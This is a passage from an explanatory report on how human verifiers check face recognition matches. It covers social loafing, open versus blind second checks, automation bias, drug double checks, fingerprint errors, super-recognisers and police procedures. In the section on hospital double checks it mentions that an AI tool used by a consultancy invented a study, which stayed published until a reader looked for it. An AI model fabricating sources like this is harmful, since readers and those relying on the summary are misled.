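An officer who wrongly confirms a match may face a complaint or a court case, while a student in the 2016 chemical plant experiment received 15 euros or some course credit whatever happened. The officer would probably take more care, and some of the laboratory difference between one person and two may come from participants who never cared much about the plant.

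But real work also has features that make loafing more likely. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of people working alongside a robot, acknowledges that participants in a laboratory know they are being watched. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes the researchers' view that the loss of motivation is much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it describes a guard watching alerts on a night shift rather well. Cymek told Robohub that the assumptions need testing in real workplaces with skilled workers.

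Training has helped somewhat in studies that compare trained and untrained people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and people recruited online the same tutoring decisions, along with an AI system's answers. When the AI's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors got 66% of the decisions wrong and the online participants 75.5%. Without AI advice, people made fewer errors on the same questions, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Expertise seems to have given the tutors some resistance to bad advice, but 66% is still a high error rate for experts. Everyone worked individually, so the comparison concerns trust in the machine and does not show whether trained people loaf less in pairs.

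Serious consequences do not reliably prevent loafing either, as the two fighter pilots over Iraq illustrate. Their accident shows that professionals, not only students, can rely too much on each other, though one case cannot show how often they do.

A study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers casts doubt on the remedy. Professional pilots flew simulated flights in an airline-type cockpit where the automation sometimes misled them, and holding some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

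Accountability did not improve pilots, but individual feedback might still help officers who work in pairs. The pilots seem to have flown alone, since Skitka described nearly all the earlier research on automation bias as concerning single decision-makers, so there was no loafing between partners for accountability to reduce. In the 2018 experiments, individual feedback raised people with partners only to the level of people working alone. Scoring each verifier may therefore remove the effect of having a colleague but leave trust in the machine roughly unchanged. Explaining automation bias to verifiers, as Skitka did with participants, is a more promising way to address that trust, though that result comes from students.

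The laboratory tasks also differ from face comparison because a careful person could get them right. Anyone who clicked on the two buttons in the simulated plant could see whether the temperature was high, and anyone who glanced at the right gauge in Skitka's cockpit could see that it was not in the red. The experiments therefore measure whether people look. Those results probably carry over to trained officers, though nobody has measured how large the effect is for them. A verifier comparing photographs of two similar-looking strangers can look for a full minute and still be wrong. Individual scores will give her a reason to look that long, but they cannot make her better at telling the two faces apart.

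## Whether the second verifier should see the first answer

Participants in the Berlin monitoring experiments loafed even though they did not see what their partners had checked. The immigration officer at the port knows his colleague's answer, so his check is open rather than blind. An open check adds another way to rely on a colleague, because the second person can copy the first person's answer.

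### What the second person can copy

Suppose face recognition software in a shopping centre flags a man at the door as a possible banned shoplifter, and one guard confirms the match. In an open check, a second guard sees her answer along with the two pictures, and he can compare the pictures or just agree with her.

Copying has the same effect as correlated errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed matches, each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of the wrong ones. If the second verifier copies the first on half the cases and judges the rest independently, he accepts 60% of the wrong matches that reach him, because he accepts all of those he copies and a fifth of the others. A correlation of 0.5 gave the same figure. If nothing else links the two people's errors, the correlation equals the share of cases in which he copies, and a blind check reduces it to zero.

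An open check has advantages too. The first guard can say what she based her answer on ("look at the left ear"), and her colleague can test that in seconds. He also has less work, because he looks only at the 830 of 1,000 matches she confirms. A blind check gives him about 20% more work, because it has to include the 170 she rejects. Otherwise he would know that she had confirmed every match he received.

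Sending the rejected matches to a second verifier has some value. Of the 170, 90 were right, and an independent second verifier would confirm 81 of them, along with 16 of the 80 wrong ones. If the guards are looking for a lost child, those 97 disagreements are probably worth a third person's time. If they are looking for shoplifters, the deployer could send the second guard all the confirmed matches and a small random sample of the rejected ones. But with 40 rejected matches mixed in with 830 confirmed ones, he could assume the first guard had said yes and be right 95% of the time, so the sample would do little to hide her answer.

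If the two guards check one after the other, the man at the door waits for both examinations, whether or not the second guard sees the first answer. He waits only for the slower guard if both check at the same time without seeing each other's answers.

### Second checkers in a simulated chemical plant

Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested open and blind checks in 2022, in two laboratory experiments on quality control. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes these experiments and adds two more. Participants in the 2022 experiments did three jobs at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. Some checked alone, while others were the first or second member of a two-person team. A warning that a product was deficient did not indicate which measurement was off, so anyone verifying a partner's warning had to check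 every measurement.

In the blind experiment, the second checkers did not see their partner's ratings. The researchers expected both team members to loaf, but neither did.

In the open experiment, the second checkers saw a highly reliable partner's ratings and did substantially less checking themselves. They did not put the saved effort into their other task, for which they alone were responsible. *Lean back or lean in?* adds that they checked less and less as they learned how good the partner was, and that they missed more defects than people working alone. The first checkers, who knew a colleague would see their ratings, did not loaf.

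The pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person did, in both the open and the blind experiment. Even someone who checks much less still looks at some of what their partner skipped, so the open check lost only part of the benefit of a second person.

Two older studies that Cymek describes suggest that the partner's reliability matters. Conte and Jacobs had people check a document that somebody else had already reviewed. The second reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. Marija Bertović had people search ultrasound images of a copper component for flaws. Some believed that the inspector before them was very experienced, yet they found as many flaws as the others. The earlier inspector had caught only 66% of the flaws, and they could see this.

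Both results fit the earlier calculation, in which a careful first verifier left the second with less reason to look.

### Searching for a hidden letter

In her 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the competing jobs. Participants had to find a letter E hidden in grey, noisy images made to resemble breast X-rays, and ignore the letter F. The images were blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they looked at and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets. A coloured frame reminded people to hurry if they spent more than about nine seconds on an image. Each group had about 20 people.

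Finding a target letter in Cymek's task corresponds to noticing that a proposed match is wrong. Cymek counted a letter as found if either partner marked it, much as either verifier can stop a match under a two-person rule.

The blind experiment again showed no loafing in either position. Lone participants found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets in each quarter of the session, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10, differences that could easily be chance. Together, the pairs found 6.38, or 71%. If the two inspectors' misses had been independent, their individual scores would have given a pair about 73%, so there was little sign that they tended to miss the same letters. Missing a letter in noise may depend largely on where an inspector happened to look, whereas two guards who both look straight at someone resembling a known shoplifter have less reason to reach different answers.

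The gain came with roughly the increases in time and false targets one would expect. Pairs spent a combined 15.31 seconds per image, against 7.95 for a person alone, and marked 3.00 false targets per session, against 1.60.

In the open experiment, the second inspectors saw red marks where their partner had supposedly found a letter, but Cymek had scripted the marks. They were all correct for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, as if a good colleague had tired. That left nine targets for the second inspector to find without help.

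| Open experiment | One person alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also found about as many of the nine unmarked targets as people working alone did. This effect is much smaller than the drop in 2022. Cymek suggests that people are less tempted to rely on a partner when they have only one task.

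Some of the gap between the two inspectors may come from the first one trying harder. First inspectors took about 17% longer than lone participants, perhaps because they expected a colleague to see their marks, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An open check may therefore shift effort from the second person to the first. The second inspectors also seemed partly aware that they were making less effort. They agreed less than the first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 on a seven-point scale, again on the edge of significance). Cymek takes this as a sign of a deliberate choice, possibly a "quick-check mentality".

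In the last quarter, pairs found about 67% of the targets in the open experiment and 70% in the blind one. Cymek concludes that neither method was clearly better, but I would not put much weight on that tie.

The second inspectors in the open experiment saw scripted marks instead of their partner's, so the pairs never really worked together. The script also never marked anything wrongly, so nobody could go along with a colleague's false alarm. A missing mark is probably a weaker cue than the word "confirmed" beside a wrong match. With groups of about 20, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences between people working alone and people in pairs.

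### Why taking turns may differ from watching together

Blind partners in these experiments kept up their effort. Partners who monitored an automated system at the same time did not, although they didn't see each other's checks either. Team scoring doesn't explain the difference, because Cymek told the blind inspectors in 2024 that only their joint performance would count, and people in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* put in less effort under the same condition.

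Task difficulty may explain part of this. Cymek notes that people tend to loaf less on hard tasks because they feel their contribution is needed. Someone who finds four in ten letters may well suspect that a partner would find others.

If its members loaf, a pair also keeps more of its advantage on a hard task than on an easy one. In the blind experiment, a person working alone found about 40% of the targets. A pair whose misses were independent would find more than that unless each partner found less than about 22%.

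The way the work arrives could matter too. In the 2016 plant experiment, people could skip a proposal by doing nothing until it vanished, whereas the inspectors in 2024 had a stack of images to get through. Neither set of experiments tested the same task both ways, so this is a guess. It is encouraging for a deployer that wants two guards to check at the same time, because requiring each guard to record an answer to every match would make the task more like the inspectors' than the plant monitoring.

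### Signed checks and independent checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a consultancy's review of the practice, distinguishes independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug and dose without information from the other that could sway the result. In a primed check, one nurse gives the other the answer by asking, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?"

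Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) measured how often each kind of check happens. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses carried one out more than 90% of the time. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent, which an auditor who only counted signatures would have missed.

Where the policy required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The sample included 36 independent checks, so this is evidence against primed checks but almost no evidence about independent ones. Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had somewhat fewer errors. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a particular doubt in mind, which gives the colleague something to look for. Careful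 nurses may also ask more often, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The Human Reliability review includes an anecdote from its author's earlier research on hospital wards, about a nurse who gave up because she could not find a second person. Others did a "goldfish check", their name for looking at a bag of clear fluid from so far away that they could tell only that it had no goldfish in it.

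Matthew Douglass and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial in which 43 pairs of nurses cared for a simulated patient and faced two planted errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. All the nurses who used a double check caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance in a trial of this size. A second nurse seems to help, but most double checks still missed the wrong dose. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label but has to recalculate the dose to check it, and has little reason to do so after hearing the first answer.

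A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm compared with single-checking. A 2023 review of industries outside healthcare, by McMullan and colleagues, found only nine quantitative studies and no evidence that two people detect errors better than one. Most of the nine were small and used university students, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Human Reliability, which summarises both reviews, used an AI tool to help with its summaries and admits that the tool invented a study, which stayed on the page until a reader tried to find it.

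### Checking together or apart

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) later directly compared two ways of double-checking in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs on a 32-minute rail control simulation, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked collaboratively. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

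Participants were also more accurate at matching two pieces of information than at analysing and combining several, which fits the nurses' trouble with the wrong dose. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment does not show whether either method is better than one person working alone. It also does not isolate the effect of seeing the other person's answer, since people who check together also talk, divide the work and wait for each other.

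In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same X-rays. A Dutch study cited by Cymek found that blind second readings caught slightly more cancers than open ones but also produced slightly more false alarms. For a two-person rule on face matches, the equivalent would be stopping a few more wrong matches and rejecting a few more correct ones.

### Fingerprints and the Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners work much like face verifiers. Software searches a large database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene, an examiner decides whether one of them matches, and a second examiner verifies the decision.

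In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer search returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent two weeks in custody. An expert appointed by the court also confirmed the match, on the same day that Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man.

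The Mayfield case is often used to argue for blind verification, and the open check may well have contributed to the mistake. But the US Justice Department's Inspector General, who reviewed the case in 2006, also pointed to the unusual similarity of the two prints. A search through tens of millions of people tends to turn up prints this similar, just as a face search tends to turn up similar faces. The Inspector General found that after seeing the resemblance, the examiners began to see details in the blurred print that Mayfield's clear one had suggested. A blind verifier who compared the same two prints could have made the same mistake.

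Spanish examiners knew of the FBI's conclusion but still reported in April that the prints did not match. They belonged to a different organisation and had no senior colleague to contradict, which may have protected them better than not knowing the FBI's answer would have.

An experiment shows more directly how an earlier answer can influence an examiner. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years before, but told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three now decided that the same prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer. Five people is a very small sample, and being told about a famous error is a stronger hint than a colleague's signature.

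Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011), some of them from the FBI's laboratory, tested 169 fingerprint examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same person. Several examiners judged each pair, so the researchers could check whether a second examiner would have corrected each mistake. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair, so independent verification would have caught every false match. It would also have caught most of the wrongful exclusions.

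This supports blind verification, with two reservations. The study had only six false matches, too few to rule out that a pair of prints like the one in the Mayfield case misleads one examiner after another. And if a laboratory sends only matches for verification, it won't catch wrongful exclusions, and the second examiner will know that the first found a match.

### Choosing a blind check, and what it leaves visible

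On this evidence a deployer should probably choose the blind check, though the measured advantage is modest. It prevents the second verifier from copying the first, and it matters most when the first verifier is very good, because the second may then relax in an open check. It requires about 20% more examinations in the worked example, or less if the deployer sends only a sample of the rejected matches. The verifiers can still compare reasons once both answers are in the log, which keeps much of the benefit of an open check.

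Even when two verifiers cannot see each other's answers, both have seen the machine's. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it had supposedly found. The robot's marks were right about 95% of the time, but it missed five defects near the end. Students who saw its marks found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone, although both groups searched almost all of each board.

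Those figures give a rough idea of how much a blind check doesn't fix. If two people each saw the robot's marks but not each other's, and missed defects independently, together they would find about 88% of the defects the robot had missed. One person who never saw the robot's marks found 84%. A correlation of only 0.2 between the two people's misses would erase the difference, and some correlation is likely because the same marks would mislead both people.

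A deployer can hide the software's similarity score from both verifiers, but hiding that the software proposed a match is harder, since the two pictures are on the screen only because the software matched them.

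## Checking a face match: people and procedure

People are much worse at judging whether two photographs show the same person when that person is a stranger rather than someone they know, and a verifier nearly always works with strangers. Most people expect to be good at the task because they recognise their friends at a glance, even in bad light or after years apart.

### Why strangers' faces are hard

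You know what changes about a friend's face and what doesn't because you have seen it tired, laughing and half turned away. A verifier comparing two photographs of a stranger has only the photographs. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* describes the best available approach as, to some degree, "image matching". The verifier can mistake two people for one because they have a similar pose and haircut, or fail to match two photographs of the same person because they were taken with different lenses or ten years apart.

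The same article recounts experiments by Megreya and Burton that suggest recognizing familiar faces and matching strangers' faces are different skills. People who did well at matching strangers' faces also did well when the faces were upside down, but they were not reliably better with the faces of people they knew. A doorman who is good at recognizing regulars may therefore be no better than anyone else at comparing two photos of a stranger.

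*Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* distinguishes two ways to compare faces. A verifier can compare them feature by feature (ears, nose, jawline) or take in each face as a whole. Police and passport officers usually learn the first method, but experiments on whether it helps have given inconsistent results. *Understanding face matching* notes that researchers know a good deal about what makes the task harder but comparatively little about how people do it.

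Even when photographs are sharp, evenly lit and show similar expressions, people misjudge up to 20% of face pairs, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. Time pressure and long sessions make them less accurate. As a session goes on, they increasingly fail to notice when two faces belong to different people, which is the error that leads to wrongful confirmations.

Checkers make mistakes even when the person is present. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no better than students at comparing faces, and officers with long service were no better than new ones, though some officers were very accurate.

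### Why a large search makes it harder

If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like you to fool a careful verifier, a database of 1,000 people probably contains nobody like that, but a database of ten million contains about a hundred. Face recognition software searches for the most similar faces, so it will put some of those hundred at the top of its list, and the verifier will never see the millions of people who look nothing like you.

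In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how accurately people check the software's matches. For each photograph from a set of real Australian passport applications, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight most similar faces. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not among the eight.

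In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists right when the applicant was an adult, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Children were harder to match even though their two photographs were taken about six years apart, compared with nearly ten for adults. The second experiment compared three groups, who had 18 seconds for each list. Untrained people got 47.6% right, and passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their daily work did essentially no better, at 48.1%. Seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their working day comparing faces, got 69.1%.

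Each list had nine possible answers, so a person who got half the lists wrong still did better than chance. But the error rate was much higher than the roughly 30% in earlier experiments, where people chose from ten faces that researchers had picked by hand. The long gap between photographs explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain why people also did so badly on lists that didn't contain the applicant, which White and colleagues attribute to the software finding better lookalikes than a researcher could.

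The results by race fit this explanation. People usually do worse with faces of another race, but here accuracy was slightly higher for applicants who were not white (52% against 48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and could probably find closer lookalikes. White and colleagues hadn't set out to test this and were cautious about it.

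A live watchlist has the same problem when the crowd is large, even if the list is short. A camera that compares 130,000 passers-by (the number in the first week of the Western Australian trial) with a list of 1,000 people makes 130 million comparisons. The alerts are the few dozen most similar pairs, so a verifier checking a false alert is again comparing two people who look unusually alike.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and software

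Specialist examiners scored 69%, far above everyone else, and later research has mostly confirmed that some people are much better at matching faces than others. In the largest comparison, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), 184 people judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be very difficult. Most had three months and could use their own tools, but students did the test in one sitting.

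Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Phillips and colleagues turned the ratings into a score called the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that someone rates a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| Group | Difficult pairs, 2018 (median AUC) | Search lists, 2015 (correct) |
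|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 0.68 | 48% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | not tested |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | not tested |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 | 48% |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 | 69% |

Facial examiners do slow, detailed comparisons that can end up in court. Reviewers do quicker ones, often to produce leads for an investigation. Super-recognisers have a natural talent for faces and usually no training. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but all were more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and the students.

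The reviewers look quite different in the two columns. They were different people, and the job title seems to cover a wide range of training and working conditions. The passport staff had little training and 18 seconds, while the reviewers in 2018 had training, tools and three months. An employer who reads that "facial reviewers" are nearly as good as examiners should check which kind of reviewer it is hiring.

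Scores also varied widely within groups. Each specialist group included at least one person who scored below the typical student, and every group except the students included somebody who made no mistakes. But examiners rarely made confident errors, giving the top rating of +3 to fewer than 1% of the pairs that showed different people.

Phillips and colleagues tested four algorithms on the same pairs. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the students, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the typical examiner. The test was small, and the researchers had picked many of the pairs because they were difficult for software from 2006. Software has improved since, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes modern systems as often much better than the average person.

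A verifier may well now be worse than the software at telling similar faces apart. She can still be useful if she makes different mistakes or notices something the software does not use.

Super-recognisers have continued to do well in later work. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them got 97% right on a test of difficult pairs, against 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. On search lists like those of 2015, they got 76%, against 69% for examiners and 46% for students. With so few people, the gap between super-recognisers and examiners could be chance, but both groups beat the students by too much for chance to explain.

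Talent and training seem to produce different habits. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners use the whole rating scale and agree with one another more, while super-recognisers tend to give very confident answers. A force that hires by talent also has to decide what counts as talent. *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) criticises researchers for defining super-recognisers inconsistently and using different tests to find them.

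### What a second pair of eyes adds

A second verifier makes face matching more accurate, and the evidence for this is better than for most tasks psychologists have studied. In *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) had students decide whether two photographs showed the same person, either alone or in pairs who shared a screen and discussed the decision. Pairs were more accurate. An experimenter's presence made no difference to people working alone, so the gain didn't come simply from having company.

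On a fairly easy test, the pairs got 93.9% right, not significantly better than the 90.6% that the stronger member of each pair had scored alone, which suggests that the weaker member mostly deferred. On a harder set of photographs, the pairs got 86.7% right, compared with 80.6% for the stronger members alone, so both people were contributing something.

Working in a pair also improved the weaker student's performance when the two went back to working alone, while the stronger student's stayed the same. Students who worked alone in all three rounds didn't improve. The experiments were short and the groups small, but pairing is an inexpensive way to train people if the improvement lasts.

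Discussion therefore worked well here, although in Chiang's experiment on reoffending it led groups to follow a computer's wrong advice more often. The obvious difference is that Dowsett and Burton's students had no computer advising them.

Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020) tested whether discussion makes pairs better at matching faces. They compared people working alone, pairs who discussed each case, and simulated pairs, made by averaging the ratings of two people who had never spoken. Individuals had an average AUC of 0.86 and the pairs who talked had 0.91. The simulated pairs did just as well as the talking ones. A talking pair's performance could be predicted from that of its more accurate member, so conversation seems mainly to help people work out whom to believe.

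On this evidence, a deployer loses no accuracy by having two guards answer separately, and avoids the risk that one persuades the other to change their answer.

Averaging two verifiers' ratings differs from requiring both to confirm a match. If one verifier rates a match +3 and the other −1, the average is +1, which leans towards a match, but under the AI Act the match fails because only one person has confirmed it. Averaging makes a pair better at telling right matches from wrong ones, while requiring two confirmations also makes the pair stricter. Strictness is usually the purpose of the rule, but the laboratory gains don't guarantee that a deployer will also lose fewer right matches.

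Adding a third verifier can recover some of the right matches lost when two people must both agree. *Face matching as a majority* (Kramer and Javorková, 2025) found in three tests that going with the majority was the best way to combine people's answers. In the earlier example, two independent verifiers together confirmed 4 of the 100 wrong matches and 729 of the 900 right ones. If a third independent verifier settles every disagreement, about 10 wrong matches and 875 right ones are confirmed. That is about 146 more right matches and 6 more wrong ones, and it is better than a single verifier on both counts. The gain would be smaller if the verifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

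### Choosing the two people

An employer could test everyone and pick the best. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues tried this with 114 students in *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018). The students took standard face tests and a copy of the passport task, with lists of four faces instead of eight. A week later they did the passport task again with new faces.

Selecting people who scored at least one standard deviation above average on the tests raised accuracy from 70.5% to 77.9%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 20.8% to 13.1% on lists where the right person was missing. The seven-point gain is useful but much smaller than the professional examiners' 20-point lead, and some of the people who had passed the tests then performed below average. The examiners' lead is probably due partly to training, motivation and the tendency of people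 who are bad at matching faces to leave the job.

People's scores on the passport task were a better predictor of their scores a week later than either standard test or a questionnaire about their own ability. So a shopping centre should test guards on pictures from its own camera rather than on studio portraits.

Averaging several people's answers helped more than selecting better people. One unselected student had an average AUC of 0.873, and the averaged answers of three reached 0.941. Three students who had passed the tests reached 0.963, so the two gains add up. But there is a limit to how much averaging can make up for low individual skill. In the test by Phillips and colleagues, averaging ten students gave a median AUC of 0.88, below the 0.93 of one typical examiner. Averaging two reviewers gave 0.93, the same as one examiner.

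Balsdon and colleagues also found some teams that were better than their members' scores would predict. The reason was temperament more than eyesight. Some people lean towards saying "match" and others towards "no match", and averaging their answers cancels out these leanings. Under a rule that needs two confirmations, the leanings don't cancel, because the stricter person decides. Pairing someone who habitually says yes with someone who habitually says no therefore leaves, in effect, one verifier.

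Super-recognisers may make unusually good partners for one another. In the 2018 test, the median AUC was 0.83 for one super-recogniser and 0.98 for two, a larger gain than in any other group. Their mistakes may overlap less than examiners' do, which would fit Hahn's finding that examiners agree with one another more. But the test included only 13 super-recognisers and 20 pairs of photographs, too few to justify assigning staff on this basis.

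People also make more mistakes with faces of a race other than their own. *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification* (Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole, 2023) reports that combining several people's judgements substantially improves accuracy. Choosing two verifiers of different races seems sensible for a racially mixed crowd, since they should make different mistakes.

### What the algorithm's answer does to the verifier

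In most of these experiments nobody told the participants what a computer thought. Real verifiers always know that the software has proposed a match.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of that knowledge in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 343 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw just the faces. Others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told either that a computer had produced it or that a person had. The researchers labelled each pair "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

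| What the volunteers saw | Wrongly accepted two different people | Correctly accepted one person |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels made people more or less willing to call a given resemblance a match, but no worse at seeing differences between faces. An earlier study had attributed such effects to distraction, but Howard and colleagues argue that their data rule this out. If they are right, telling verifiers to concentrate harder will not help much, because they were already paying attention.

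The shift compounds when two people verify a match. If their errors were otherwise independent, two people who had both seen the label "same person" would jointly accept about 6% of the wrong matches, compared with under 4% for two people who had seen no label. The pair who saw the label would confirm only slightly more of the right matches, 52% against 49%.

The label had the same effect whether it came from a person or a computer, although volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. So a colleague's "confirmed" on the screen is probably about as persuasive as the machine's, which is another reason to hide the first verifier's answer from the second.

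Later studies have found conditions that strengthen an algorithm's influence on people matching faces. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found more influence when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they were rushed, and also describes an experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them. Poor images and time pressure are normal when a live camera is used on a busy street.

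The same article also reports that people were more accurate with help from a real face recognition system than without it, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found such help useful for catching impostors who turn up rarely. A good system is right most of the time, so people who lean towards its answer are right more often too. But two-person rules exist for the cases when the system is wrong, and in those cases leaning towards its answer does harm.

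A deployer can avoid this and still use the score by waiting until both verifiers have answered. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the best algorithm's score with the rating of one examiner who hadn't seen it was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

Howard's volunteers saw a label such as "same person", not a similarity score, so the case for hiding scores is an inference from labels. The inference is fairly safe, because "0.91" beside two faces is probably at least as suggestive as "same person". The case for hiding watchlist details, such as the name and the alleged offence, rests on the fingerprint examiners who changed their minds after hearing a misleading story about where the prints came from. Verifiers don't need these details to compare faces, but the officer who approaches the person needs to know whether they may be armed. The details should therefore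 appear as soon as both verifiers have confirmed the match, but not before.

### How police forces check

Police arrangements differ mainly in how much time and skill go into the second check. The Metropolitan Police's checks on London's streets broadly resemble those at the British ports. An operator looks at the alert, and an officer near the camera decides whether to approach. That officer sees the person as well as the picture, as White's passport officers did, but has only seconds to decide and knows that the computer has flagged a match and a colleague has accepted it.

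The Dutch police send searches of recorded images to trained examiners at a national centre, so the detective looking for a suspect doesn't make the comparison. Based on the figures above, this probably helps more than adding a second untrained officer. It suits recorded images because the examiners don't have to decide before the person leaves.

Detroit changed its rules after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A search with a still from the shop's camera had produced his driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up. Under the June 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from a face search unless other evidence connects that person to the crime.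 The city also agreed to train its officers and to review earlier cases in which it had used the technology to get a warrant.

The rule about line-ups addresses a less obvious problem. A witness who picks the suspect from six photographs may not be giving an independent second opinion, because the software chose the suspect's photograph for its resemblance to the culprit. Of the six faces, his is likely to look most like the culprit's, whether or not he is guilty. If he is innocent, a witness who picks him repeats the software's error, and the detective may mistake this for independent eyewitness evidence.

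New York police made this mistake in 2025 with Trevis Williams, a different man with the same surname, the New York Times reported that August. A woman had reported that a delivery man exposed himself to her. Police ran a security camera image through the software, which returned several possible matches, and detectives put Williams's photograph in a line-up. The woman picked him, and police arrested him in April. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case ended in July.

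Several people had by then agreed that he was the culprit. The police had selected his photograph from the candidates, the victim had recognised him, and officers had acted on her word. Because they were all relying on his face, measuring him with a tape measure would have been a better second check than any of their judgments.

### A procedure a force could follow

The table shows one way to arrange the checks, with the support for each step. A police force might adopt this arrangement even where national law exempts the force from the AI Act's second verification.

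| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Test possible verifiers on images like the ones they will judge, and choose the best scorers. | Experiments on faces, with a modest gain of about 7 points |
| Use trained examiners or proven super-recognisers for searches of large databases. | Experiments on faces, with a large gain but few specialists tested |
| Hide the similarity score, the software's ranking, the name and the alleged offence from both verifiers. | Face experiments on "same" and "different" labels, fingerprint research for the background details, inference for the rest |
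| Have both verifiers rate the match separately before either sees the other's answer. | Face experiments in which separate answers did as well as discussion, and in which labels from a person swayed people |
| Act only if both confirm. For recorded images, send a disagreement to one further verifier, whose answer is final. | Face experiments on majorities; stopping after one further person is a matter of judgement |
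| Let the verifiers compare reasons after both answers are in the log. | Student experiments in which the weaker partner improved |
| Keep sessions short and avoid deadlines where possible. | Face experiments on fatigue and time pressure, though none fixes the right length of a shift |
| Before an arrest, find evidence that doesn't depend on the face, and don't use a line-up based on the search as that evidence. | Wrongful arrests and the Detroit settlement, not experiments |

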